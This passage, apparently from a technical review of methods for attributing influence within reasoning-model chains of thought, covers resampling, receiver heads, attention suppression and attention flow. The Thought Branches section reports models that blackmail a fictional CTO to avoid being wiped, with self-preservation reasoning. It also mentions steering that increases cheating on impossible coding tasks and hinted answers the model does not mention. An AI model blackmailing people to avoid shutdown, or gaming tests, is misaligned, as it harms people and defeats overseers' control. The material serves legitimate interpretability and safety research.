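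Planning and uncertainty sentences often get replacements with a different meaning, while computations and problem setups do so less often. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores become unreliable when fewer than about 10 replacements pass the filter. The scores are also biased upward, because a KL divergence can't be negative and random differences between two samples raise it even when the sentence has no effect. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts in each set, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.01 on average. With only 10 rollouts left after filtering, it would score about 0.055. The bias grows with the number of possible answers. If an answer appears only after replacement, the formula divides by zero, so anyone who computes it from samples first has to adjust the counts.

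### The effect of one sentence on a later one

The same rollouts can also link sentences to each other. For a later sentence S_j, the measure is a difference between two probabilities:

importance(S_i → S_j) = P(S_j appears, given S_i) − P(S_j appears, given T_i ≉ S_i).

A rollout counts as containing S_j if its closest sentence has a similarity of at least 0.8 to S_j. The value is positive if S_i makes the later sentence S_j more likely and negative if S_i makes it less likely.

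In one trace, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The correct answer is 90, but the model counted 48 fours in the units place, one too few, and arrived at 89. The sentence stating this result raised the probability of the next one, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", by 0.24. That remark raised the probabilities of five later sentences that check the work by 0.25 to 0.32 each, though the trace still ended with a wrong answer. Some links were negative. For example, adding up all the 4s lowered the probability of a later re-check of the hundreds place by 0.22.

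These links are total effects and can overlap. The sentence with the result 89 also raised the probability of the first check by 0.17, and some of that presumably ran through the doubt in between, though resampling doesn't show how much. Bogdan and colleagues tried to isolate direct links by blocking attention to a sentence. Their online tool draws the trace as a graph of sentences, with larger nodes for the important ones, which gives some idea of the path from the first plan to the answer. The revised paper also uses links between sentences to predict how difficult a problem is and to compare how sequential or diffuse the reasoning is in different subjects.

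### Twenty traces from competition mathematics

The main experiment used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on traces from its larger reasoning model R1. Bogdan and colleagues had the model attempt 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, ten times each. They picked 10 that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This choice makes sense because if the model always gets a problem right, no sentence has much room to change the answer. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

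Thought Anchors samples 100 rollouts from every sentence position in these traces, with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. These common settings make the sampler favour likely tokens and drop the least likely ones. The scores depend on these settings. At a temperature of zero, all rollouts from one position would be identical, so a sentence could only have an all-or-nothing effect. The analysis leaves out the end of each trace, after the point where more than 98% of rollouts give the same answer.

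Planning and uncertainty sentences had higher average counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and computation sentences. Problem setup, which comes near the start, scored moderately high. Self-checking scored lower, and final answer emission scored lowest. Forced answering gave a different ranking, with active computation at the top.

Both rankings can be right because they measure different things. For example, a model might choose the unusual plan of listing all the cases and then carry it out. The invented numbers below show how often the answer would be correct at three points in such a trace.

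| Text so far ends with | Correct if forced to answer | Correct if allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| the sentence before the plan | 10% | 40% |
| the plan | 10% | 80% |
| the last step of the count | 80% | 80% |

A model forced to answer right after stating its plan does no better than before the plan, because it hasn't counted anything yet. Its answers improve only after the computation, so the computation appears responsible for all of the improvement. If the model is allowed to finish instead, its answers improve once the plan is stated. The result is practically settled before the count begins, because a model that has decided to list the cases will go on to list them. In the most detailed example in *Thought Anchors*, a conversion from base 16, the highest-ranked sentence was a change of plan that forced answering did not identify as important.

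Counterfactual importance measures how much difference it makes that the model wrote this sentence and not one of the alternatives it might have written. A necessary step, such as a computation, can therefore score zero if the model is certain to take it. In the invented trace, the answer depends entirely on the count, but the count scores zero because the model would have done it anyway, in these words or others. The measure is good for finding where a trace could have gone another way, but it's a poor guide to which steps the model used to get its answer.

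Similarly, when a trace contains two sufficient reasons for the same answer, replacing either one changes little, so both score low. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully deal with this. An idea can also reappear a few sentences after it is removed, a problem that the follow-up paper *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses.

### What one trace costs

An average trace has 144 sentences, so running 100 rollouts at each position takes about 14,400 rollouts. The rollouts that keep sentence 20 also serve as the replacements for sentence 21, because both start from a text that ends with sentence 20. If each sentence required two fresh sets, the trace would need twice as many rollouts.

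If half of the trace remains on average, each rollout adds about 2,100 tokens, and the rollouts for one trace total roughly 30 million tokens, about 7,200 times the length of the trace itself. All 20 traces together need about 600 million. The number of tokens needed per trace grows with the square of its length, because a trace that is twice as long has twice as many positions and each rollout is twice as long. A trace ten times as long as these would need about 3 billion tokens.

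That takes a lot of compute, but the rollouts can run in parallel, and researchers don't have to read them as they do attribution graphs. Each sentence gets one score, so a researcher can go straight to the few sentences with the highest scores. This is very useful because, according to Bogdan and colleagues, people who simply read a trace often miss the most important sentences. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on any model whose provider lets them supply a partial trace and have the model continue it.

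*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs less compute than resampling. It criticizes resampling for how much compute it needs and for not being local, because resampling scores a sentence by what happens in other traces and not by its effect on the text the model actually wrote. Both criticisms are fair, although a total effect can't be measured without other traces. The paper is mistaken, however, in stating that resampling gives no scores from one unit of text to another, since the sentence-to-sentence measure gives such scores.

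Another way to save compute is to predict the scores. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports that probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) can reliably identify important sentences. This would make it practical to scan many traces. But a probe trained on resampling scores still requires rollouts to produce its training data, and it will learn any errors in the scores.

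### How far to trust the ranking

The similarity filter is the weakest part of the method because it decides which rollouts count. Embedding models capture a sentence's topic and wording better than its exact numbers. If the model writes "6 × 65536 = 393216" in one rollout and gets the last digits wrong in another, the two sentences will probably have a similarity well above 0.8. The filter then discards the second rollout as a repetition, although the error could change the answer. Arithmetic errors are one of the main ways a computation could matter, so the filter may lower the scores of computations in particular. Noise from small samples should raise those scores, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

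The threshold has a similar weakness, because 0.8 is the median for one dataset and one embedding model. Changing either would change the threshold, so scores from different studies aren't strictly comparable. *Thought Branches* also takes replacements below the median but uses a different embedding model. *Exploration of Counterfactual Importance and Attention Heads* computes the measure with two kinds of embedding, but only for one problem. A larger check wouldn't need new rollouts, since Bogdan and colleagues have published theirs. Anyone could filter them again, for example with a language model that judges whether the numbers in two sentences agree, and see whether planning sentences still score higher than other kinds.

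Ten problems are also very few, and the nearly 2,900 sentences they supply aren't all independent, since many come from the same trace. The problems cover only one subject and a narrow range of difficulty, where the model succeeds about half the time. A sentence's position may also affect its score. The answer is often almost settled late in a trace, so types of sentence that tend to come late will score lower regardless of what they contribute.

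Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten questions and again found that planning and uncertainty sentences ranked above computation and fact retrieval. This suggests that the pattern does not depend on the model's size or family. It is weaker evidence about reasoning models in general, because DeepSeek trained both models on traces from R1, and they may have learned their habits of planning and backtracking from that source. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) likewise reports that many influential sentences in traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are planning or self-reflective, but that model was also trained on R1 traces, and the paper identifies influential sentences by attention rather than resampling.

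The ranking seems to change outside mathematics. *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, a replication on legal reasoning, found that the anchors there were mostly sentences that retrieve facts rather than sentences that plan. This is plausible because a legal conclusion can depend on which fact the model retrieves, while the steps that follow are fairly standard. The replication was a five-day project, so its findings are tentative, but they suggest that planning sentences are prominent specifically in hard mathematics problems, where the choice of approach often determines whether the answer is right.

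## Receiver heads and attention suppression: which sentences the model reads back

Resampling measures how much a sentence changes what the model writes later, but not how the model uses that sentence. Once a sentence is in the text, later positions can access it only through attention. *Thought Anchors* therefore adds two methods based on attention. One looks for attention heads that repeatedly attend to the same few earlier sentences. The other blocks attention to a sentence and measures how the model's later predictions change. Both methods analyze a finished trace without generating new text, so they take much less compute than resampling. But like attribution graphs, they miss any influence a sentence has by changing which words the model writes next.

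### Heads that return to the same few sentences

Each attention layer has several heads, each with its own attention pattern. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model in the main experiment, has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 in total. A head's attention pattern on a trace is a table with one row per token. Each row shows how that token's position divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to one.

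Bogdan and colleagues turn this table into one score per sentence. For each pair of sentences, they first average the attention between their tokens, which shrinks the table for a trace of average length from 4,208 by 4,208 tokens to 144 by 144 sentences. A sentence's score is the average attention it gets from all sentences at least four places later, which keeps the focus on long-range connections.

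Some heads spread their attention fairly evenly over the trace, while others concentrate it on a handful of sentences. To tell them apart, the researchers use kurtosis, a standard measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by rare extreme values. If x stands for a head's sentence scores and m for their mean, then

kurtosis = mean of (x − m)⁴ / [mean of (x − m)²]².

A bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 3. In *How does your work differ from Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bogdan and Macar give the example of a 100-sentence trace in which one sentence gets a lot of attention and the other 99 get none, for a kurtosis of about 98. If half of the sentences got equal attention and the other half got none, the kurtosis would be 1. The researchers average each head's kurtosis over the traces, and the heads with the highest averages are the receiver heads. There is no natural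 cutoff, and different analyses use the top 16, 32 or 64.

Heads differ consistently in kurtosis, and their values on half of the problems correlate at 0.67 with their values on the other half. The top 16 heads also tend to attend to the same sentences. The average correlation between two of these heads' sentence scores is 0.60, but it is 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of this agreement isn't special to receiver heads.

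A sentence's score may partly reflect its position in the trace. Attention from later positions is spread over more sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But late sentences are also close to every sentence that follows them, and attention is stronger between nearby parts of the text, which raises their scores. In a trace of 120 sentences numbered from 0, sentence 100 is at most 19 places from any later sentence, while sentence 20 can be 99 places away. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why the two effects should cancel. Their exploratory checks gave no sign that position invalidates the findings, but their only correction for it was to skip the nearest sentences.

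It isn't clear whether receiver heads are specific to reasoning models. The researchers ran the same traces through the base version of Qwen-14B and found that the highest-scoring sentences got 1.8 times as much attention through the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. They found no such difference with Llama-8B, and they call the conclusion somewhat tenuous.

### Which sentences they attend to

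Receiver heads attend most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and very little to active computation sentences. The order is similar in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but this is slightly weaker confirmation because the researchers used the top 64 heads there on the grounds that they gave clearer differences.

This only partly matches the ranking from resampling, in which self-checking sentences scored low. The two results are compatible because a check that confirms an earlier result rarely changes the answer, but the model may still refer back to the check.

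Averaging over tokens may also favour certain types of sentence. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), which studies heads that follow the reasoning while the model writes its answer, reports that a long segment can receive more attention simply because it is long. Averaging avoids that bias but could favour short sentences instead. If most of the attention to a sentence goes to one or two tokens, such as the full stop, a short sentence like "Hmm, let's see" will get a higher average than a long calculation.

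Bogdan and colleagues compared each sentence's receiver-head score with the size of its effect on later sentences in the resampling data, again leaving out the nearest ones. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the sentences in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.22 and was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so the relationship is consistent but weak. If both scores are roughly normally distributed and we pick two sentences from a trace, the one with the higher receiver-head score also has the larger resampled effect only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

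The more basic objection is that attention weights don't measure causal effect. A head can attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it, or copy something that makes no difference to the output. Bogdan and colleagues accept this, but argue that strong attention is a plausible way for a sentence to have an influence, and that the scores are useful because they take little compute and correlate with the causal measures. That seems fair for a first look at a trace. *Hiding in Plain Sight* uses receiver heads alone to decide which sentences are thought anchors, which is risky with a correlation of 0.22.

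Analyzing attention takes few resources for short texts, but each head's attention table grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of 100,000 tokens, a single head's table has 10 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

### Removing receiver heads

To test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues ablated them, removing their contribution while the model ran. The model attempted 32 MATH problems 16 times each. For comparison, they ablated the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers, so that the choice of layers couldn't explain any difference.

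The intact model was right 64% of the time. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference, whether they were receiver heads or random heads. Removing 256 lowered accuracy to 49% for receiver heads and 53% for random heads, a gap too small to mean much. Removing 512 lowered it to 28% and 37% respectively, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). At that point, more than half of the heads in some late layers counted as receiver heads, so the comparison group had to include some of them, which probably narrowed the gap.

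But 512 heads are more than a quarter of the model's attention heads, much more than the small specialized group we would expect receiver heads to be. Bogdan and colleagues think so many may be necessary because a long trace gives the model many chances to correct its errors. The experiment also can't show that these heads matter because of the sentences they attend to. A more direct test would block only the receiver heads' attention to high-scoring sentences, and compare the effect with blocking their attention to low-scoring ones.

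The informal follow-up that tried two kinds of embedding also removed 20 receiver heads and recomputed counterfactual importance for one problem. Planning sentences became about twice as important, and computations became less important. If plans acted mainly through receiver heads, removing those heads should have made planning sentences less important. However, the result seems more likely to be noise than a real effect. The follow-up used only 12 rollouts, and removing 128 heads barely changes the model's accuracy, so such a large effect from removing 20 would be surprising.

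### Hiding a sentence from everything after it

Attention suppression replaces the observation of attention with an intervention. Bogdan and colleagues run the model over the finished trace once as normal and once with all attention to sentence S_i blocked, in every layer and head, for every token after it. Both runs yield a probability distribution for the next token at each position. If p_t is the normal distribution for token t and p′_t the one with S_i hidden, then

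effect of S_i on S_j = average over the tokens t in S_j of ln D_KL(p′_t ‖ p_t).

The logarithm keeps one token with a huge change from dominating the average. A single run with S_i hidden measures the effect of S_i on every later sentence, so a trace needs about one run per sentence. For an average trace, this means processing about 600,000 tokens, while resampling requires generating about 30 million.

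Attention suppression estimates a direct effect in the sense used earlier, because the text stays the same. Suppose a model plans to convert a number to decimal and then writes out the conversion. If the plan is hidden, the model can still read the written conversion, so its predictions for the answer may hardly change. Resampling the plan also captures its effect on the later text, because the model may then never do the conversion.

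The "direct" effect of S_i on S_j can still pass through the sentences in between, because hiding S_i from all later tokens also changes the internal activity of those sentences, which S_j can attend to. Isolating the single step from S_i to S_j requires blocking attention to S_i only from the tokens of S_j, while keeping the activity in between as it was. *CASE* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a prompt with an instruction, a chain of thought and an answer. If the answer can't attend to the instruction, and the internal states of the chain of thought are fixed, then the answer no longer depends directly on the instruction, though it can still depend on whatever those states have already taken from it.

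The main objection to attention suppression is that it creates a situation the model never encountered in training. For example, the model may process "That seems correct" without access to the calculation that sentence refers to. Blocking a sentence also changes how much the model attends to everything else, because the remaining weights have to add up to one. If a head gave 50% of its attention to the hidden sentence and 30% and 20% to two others, those two now get 60% and 40%. Some of the change in the predictions may therefore come from the unusual input rather than from losing what the sentence contributed.

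Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare their results with those from resampling, which doesn't have it. The two methods' estimates of how much one sentence affects another correlate in 19 of the 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider these values substantial because resampling is noisy and measures total effects. They expect a better match at short range, where less of the effect can pass through other sentences.

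The correlations show that attention suppression picks up more than noise. They can't show how much of the result is due to the unfamiliar input, because the two methods should disagree even if both work perfectly. Distance may also explain part of the agreement, if both kinds of effect are usually strongest between neighbouring sentences. Comparing only pairs that are the same number of sentences apart would show how much agreement remains.

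### How 20 bits became 19

*Thought Anchors* applies all three methods to a trace in which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B corrects its own mistake. The question is how many bits (binary digits) the base-16 number 66666 has when written in base 2. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits seem to give 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19.

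The model begins with the shortcut. In sentence 8 (counting from 0) it multiplies 5 by 4, and in sentence 11 it concludes that the number has 20 bits. In sentence 12 it expresses doubt and proposes either converting the number or checking for a leading zero. In sentence 13 it decides to calculate the decimal value and work out the number of bits from that.

The model then writes the number as 6 × 16⁴ + 6 × 16³ + 6 × 16² + 6 × 16 + 6 and adds up the terms to get 419,430. This lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the number has 19 bits. Next the model writes that it got 20 before and that the conversion may contain an error. It repeats the whole calculation and gets 419,430 again. In sentence 66 it suggests that the two answers differ because leading zeros don't count. It switches between 19 and 20 for a few more sentences, but from sentence 74 on every rollout ends with the correct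 answer.

Resampling identifies sentence 13 as the key step. Expected accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, even though sentence 12 already mentions the leading zero, and then jumps at sentence 13. The researchers list five alternatives that the model wrote at this point. Two led to the correct answer, including one that also proposed converting to decimal, and three led to a wrong one. One of those three began by noting that the first digit "in binary is 0110", which includes the decisive zero.

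The attention-based methods mostly identify later sentences. Bogdan and Macar name six sentences that get high attention from receiver heads, and these divide the trace into stages, such as computing the decimal value and noticing the discrepancy. Attention suppression finds links between sentences that are far apart. The table lists the sentences they single out.

| Sentence | What the model does | Singled out by |
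|---|---|---|
| 12 | doubts the answer 20 | suppression (affects 43 and 66) |
| 13 | decides to convert to decimal | resampling |
| 20 | starts computing the terms | receiver heads |
| 32 | arrives at 419,430 | suppression (affects 46 and 59) |
| 34 | recalls the formula for the number of bits | receiver heads |
| 42 | remembers the earlier answer 20 | receiver heads |
| 43 | restates the new answer, 19 | suppression (affects 65) |
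| 46 | decides to check its calculations | receiver heads, suppression |
| 59 | finds the decimal value correct | receiver heads, suppression |
| 64 | returns to the argument for 20 | receiver heads |
| 65 | asks why the answers differ | suppression |
| 66 | suggests that leading zeros don't count | suppression |

Bogdan and colleagues use these links to reconstruct how the model corrected itself. The model's doubt about 20 bits links to its statement that the answer is 19, which links to its question of why the two differ. The doubt also links to the explanation. A second set of links runs from the decimal value to the decision to check it, and then to its confirmation. The researchers call this pattern a tentative circuit in the chain of thought.

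The methods complement each other here because they measure different things. The trace could have gone wrong at sentence 13, since most of the later text was written because of it. Yet sentence 13 isn't among the six examples for receiver heads or in the list of suppression links. That makes sense if it influences the trace mainly through the text that followed it, because once the conversion is written down, the model has little need to read the plan again.

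The two attention-based methods overlap less than the paper suggests. Only sentences 46 and 59 appear in both lists, though several others are next to each other. Some links may also simply reflect repeated wording. Sentences 12 and 66 both mention leading zeros, so hiding sentence 12 could make the phrase in sentence 66 harder to predict just because the model can't copy it. Repeated words can't explain the links from sentence 32, since "That seems correct" shares none with "419,424+6=419,430". Even so, the account of the self-correction is based on one trace, and the researchers chose which peaks in the data to connect.

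### Tracing attention from the question to the answer

Receiver heads show how much total attention each sentence gets, but not whether that attention connects to the final answer. A sentence may get a lot of attention from a line of thought that the model later abandons. Several projects therefore follow attention through more than one step. *Thought Anchors vs Attention Anchors*, an online visualization, starts at the final answer and traces attention backwards. If the answer gives 30% of its attention to one token, and that token gives 50% of its attention to an earlier token, the path has a weight of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The earlier token's score is the sum of the weights of all paths that reach it from the answer in a chosen number of steps.

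*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into a method called FlowTracer, which builds a graph with one node per token. The edge from token i to a later token k has the weight W_ik, the attention that k gives to i, averaged over heads and layers. If these weights were used directly, the flow could grow or shrink arbitrarily along the way, because the attention a token receives has no fixed total. Much of the flow would also run into dead ends.

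FlowTracer solves both by first computing how much of each token's influence can reach the answer. This quantity, h, is 1 at the answer, and for every other token

h(i) = Σ W_ik × h(k),

summed over all later tokens k. The method then replaces each edge weight with

W′_ik = W_ik × h(k) / h(i).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two later tokens attend to token i, the first with a weight of 0.6 and the second with a weight of 0.3. The first belongs to an abandoned idea and has an h of 0.1, while the second leads to the answer and has an h of 0.8. Then h(i) is 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.3, and the new weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The second token carries most of the flow out of token i, even though its attention weight was smaller. The new weights out of each token add up to one, so no flow is lost between the question and the answer. FlowTracer sends one unit of flow in from the question and scores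 each token by how much passes through it.

In traces that Qwen3-4B-Base wrote for grade-school mathematics problems, the tokens with the highest flow were mostly punctuation marks, line breaks, operators and recurring variable names. Ordinary nouns and verbs had little flow. Dong and colleagues suggest that the high-flow tokens gather the preceding context and pass it on. If so, a full stop's high flow may reflect the content of its whole sentence, and this finding doesn't conflict with the prominence of planning sentences.

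They tested the scores by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens and letting the model write again. The answer changed in 46% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the highest flow, in 30% when they blocked random tokens and in 15% when they blocked those with the lowest flow. This is better causal evidence than a correlation, and because the model writes new text, the test includes effects that pass through the words it writes. But the high-flow group contains far more punctuation than a random one, and losing access to punctuation might disrupt a model regardless of what it is reasoning about. Blocking random punctuation marks would have been a more informative comparison than blocking random tokens.

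Dong and colleagues developed the method to improve training. In reinforcement learning on such problems, a model usually gets one reward for a whole response, and every token gets the same credit. Giving 1.5 times the weight to the 40% of tokens with the highest flow raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.4%. Responses were up to about a thousand tokens long. Selecting tokens by their highest attention scores, without following paths, gave 41.3%. Following paths therefore improved the result, but a gain in training doesn't prove that the paths match the model's reasoning. In a separate test on the 4B model, delimiters alone accounted for most of the improvement.

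The method needs a clearly marked answer to trace back from, and Dong and colleagues expect the attention graph to become noisier in traces beyond 16,000 tokens. They don't claim that attention fully explains reasoning. Like an attribution graph, their graph is also cut at the sampled token. In the base-16 trace, the graph would include any attention from the conversion back to sentence 13, but it wouldn't show that the model wrote the conversion because of that sentence.

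## Thought Branches: when a deleted idea comes back

Resampling captures influence that runs through the model's own words, but only if removing a sentence also removes its idea. Reasoning models often repeat themselves. If a plan is deleted at sentence 12, the model may propose it again at sentence 15, and the answer then stays the same even if it depends on the plan. *Thought Branches* (Uzay Macar, Paul Bogdan, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda; released October 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) deals with this by removing the idea each time it returns.

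Thought Branches argues more broadly that a single trace can't show what caused an answer, because it is only one of a vast number the model could have written. Finding out what a sentence does requires seeing how it changes the range of traces that could follow.

### Removing an idea until it stays away

Counterfactual importance checks that the replacement for a sentence has a different meaning, but it doesn't check the rest of the rollout. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is how many times its idea survives removal. For a target sentence S_i, the algorithm works as follows:

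1. Cut the trace just before S_i and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Compare every new sentence with S_i by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and find the closest match.
3. If the match is above a threshold, add one to the count, cut the text just before the matching sentence, and let the model continue from there.
4. Stop when no new sentence is above the threshold, or after a maximum number of rounds.

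Suppose sentence 12 proposes using a colleague's secret as leverage. After sentence 12 is cut, the idea returns in sentence 15. After sentence 15 is cut, it returns in sentence 21. After sentence 21 is cut, the new continuation never mentions it. The resilience score is 2 because the idea survived two of the three cuts.

The second measure, counterfactual++ importance, compares the original answers only with those from rollouts where the idea never comes back:

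importance++(S_i) = D_KL[p(A′_i | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A_i)],

where T_j is the sentence at position j in the new rollout.

In an invented example, 80% of rollouts end in blackmail when the sentence about leverage is present. The sentence is then removed, and the model writes 100 new rollouts. In 40, it restates the idea immediately. In 45, it begins with something else but returns to the idea later, and 36 of these end in blackmail. The last 15 never mention the idea, and only 3 of them end in blackmail. Counterfactual importance excludes the first 40. Of the remaining 60, 39 (65%) end in blackmail, which gives a score of 0.06. Counterfactual++ uses only the last 15, of which 20% end in blackmail, which gives a score of 0.83.

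This method requires many rollouts. In the example, 85% of continuations contain the idea. If that rate held after every cut, the model would need almost seven continuations on average to produce one without it, so collecting 100 rollouts without the idea for this one sentence would take about 670. Macar and colleagues call the amount of computation the main limitation of resampling and consider it better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model in real time.

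Discarding so many rollouts can also bias the result. In a hypothetical set of 100 rollouts sampled after the cut, 50 accept being shut down, never mention leverage and never blackmail anyone. The other 50 resist, and 45 of them bring up leverage. Of the 5 that don't, 2 still end in blackmail. Keeping only the rollouts without the idea gives a blackmail rate of 2 in 55, or about 4%. But 50 of those 55 accepted shutdown, so the idea may be absent because of that decision rather than the reverse. If one instead cuts the 45 rollouts where leverage comes up and has the model continue without it, and 40% of them still end in blackmail, that adds 18 cases to the other 2, for an overall rate of 20%.

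The formula alone describes the first of these calculations. The algorithm is closer to the second because it keeps the text written before the idea returned. It's not an exact match, because the algorithm jumps to the closest match, which may not be the earliest, so a looser version of the idea can remain in the text.

The similarity threshold produces more false matches here than in *Thought Anchors*, because the algorithm applies it to every sentence of the continuation. If each later sentence had a 2% chance of passing the threshold by accident, a 100-sentence continuation would seem to contain the deleted idea 87% of the time. Sentences near the start of a long trace will therefore look more resilient than they are. Sentence types with common wording will too, which makes comparisons between types less reliable.

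### Blackmail and the stated motive

Thought Branches mainly applies its method to a scenario that researchers at Anthropic designed to test for misbehaviour. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning includes sentences like "My primary goal is survival." Such a sentence naturally reads as the motive for the threat.

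Macar and colleagues studied four models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and ran 100 rollouts for each sentence. They used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the final responses into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and to label each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or self-preservation.

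Ordinary counterfactual importance was about equal for all sentence types. Under Counterfactual++, planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, stood out, while self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. (If two outcomes are equally likely, a score of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points.) Self-preservation sentences were also the least resilient type in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds, and inserting more of them barely changed the blackmail rate.

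The scores are well below the roughly 0.01 expected from chance with 100 rollouts in each set. This suggests either that the researchers pooled many rollouts or that nearly all rollouts ended the same way. In the second case, no sentence could have changed the outcome much, though planning sentences evidently had some effect.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the stated motive is more like a rationalization than a cause. This is a reasonable claim about the sentences but a much weaker one about the motive itself, because deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves in place whatever led the model to write it. The prompt still contains the emails about the wipe and an instruction for the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. Later tokens can attend to all of this directly. The researchers present the result as a null finding and acknowledge that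 the text and the internal representations may not match. They still regard it as evidence because, they argue, a model has to write down its goals when a problem is too complex for one forward pass.

Resampling sentences can't detect a cause that has the same influence whichever sentence the model writes. Emotion-related activity inside a different model may be an example. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, an early snapshot of the model chose blackmail 22% of the time in scenarios like the one with Alex. Adding the "desperate" vector to its activity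 raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. In a separate test on impossible programming tasks, the "desperate" vector increased cheating, in some cases with no sign of emotion in the text.

### Edits the model wouldn't have written

Earlier studies often tested whether reasoning matters by writing a sentence into the trace by hand. *Thought Branches* compares such off-policy edits with on-policy ones, which insert a sentence that the model could plausibly have written at that point. The researchers chose six kinds of sentence that might deter a model from blackmail or, in a second scenario, from whistleblowing, such as sentences that express doubt, raise ethical concerns or suggest an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's traces, or taken from other traces by the same model. For the on-policy edits, the model wrote a batch of candidates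 at the chosen position, and the researchers kept those whose embeddings matched the intended meaning.

Off-policy edits changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little. On-policy edits had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets the behaviour disappeared. The pattern was similar whether the researchers inserted the sentences at the five most important positions in each trace or at random ones.

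Thought Branches also examines how the model reacted in the text immediately around each insertion. The table shows how often it ignored the new sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but carried on as before. The last column is for problems from MATH.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored / plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored / plan changed | Mathematics: ignored / plan changed |
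|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26% / 64% | 26% / 71% | 24% / 50% |
| Handwritten | 25% / 65% | 14% / 79% | 9% / 65% |
| Same model, other trace | 28% / 62% | 18% / 78% | 23% / 49% |
| Resampled in place | 11% / 67% | 7% / 87% | 32% / 55% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as other edits, but it changed its plan only slightly more often in response to them. In mathematics, it ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. The advantage of resampled, on-policy edits therefore seems to depend on the task, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge.

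On-policy sentences may also work better because they are more specific. In one example, the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence called that idea speculative, and the model switched to emailing the board. In another example, the model ignored the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which also expresses doubt but doesn't make clear which idea it refers to. A fairer comparison would use handwritten sentences as specific as the resampled ones.

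The researchers' explanation, in their slides on *Thought Branches*, is that the model ignores or corrects a foreign sentence because it treats it as "not me" or "not relevant". The evidence for "not me" is thin. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the traces of four recent open reasoning models and asked the models whether anyone had changed the traces. Even when the models were warned that this might have happened, their accuracy was mostly only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. They did no better with their own traces than with those of other models. They were fairly good at locating an inserted sentence unrelated to the problem (43% to 90%), but very bad at locating a paraphrase or a deletion. These results fit "not relevant" better than "not me", although a model might react to an edit without being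 able to report it.

An edit that leaves the answer unchanged proves little about the sentence it replaced. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models with seven kinds of disruption, including wrong steps, invented facts and random characters, on problems that all nine had solved. The models mostly recovered and gave the right answer, especially when they were larger or the disruption came late, but recovering from some kinds of noise more than tripled the length of the trace. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports the same problem as a negative result. Intervening on single steps revealed little about their roles, because the model could get the answer from other steps.

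### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer within a few written steps. To study how a hint acts over a longer trace, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, each with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and found 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each, they picked one trace in which the model gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

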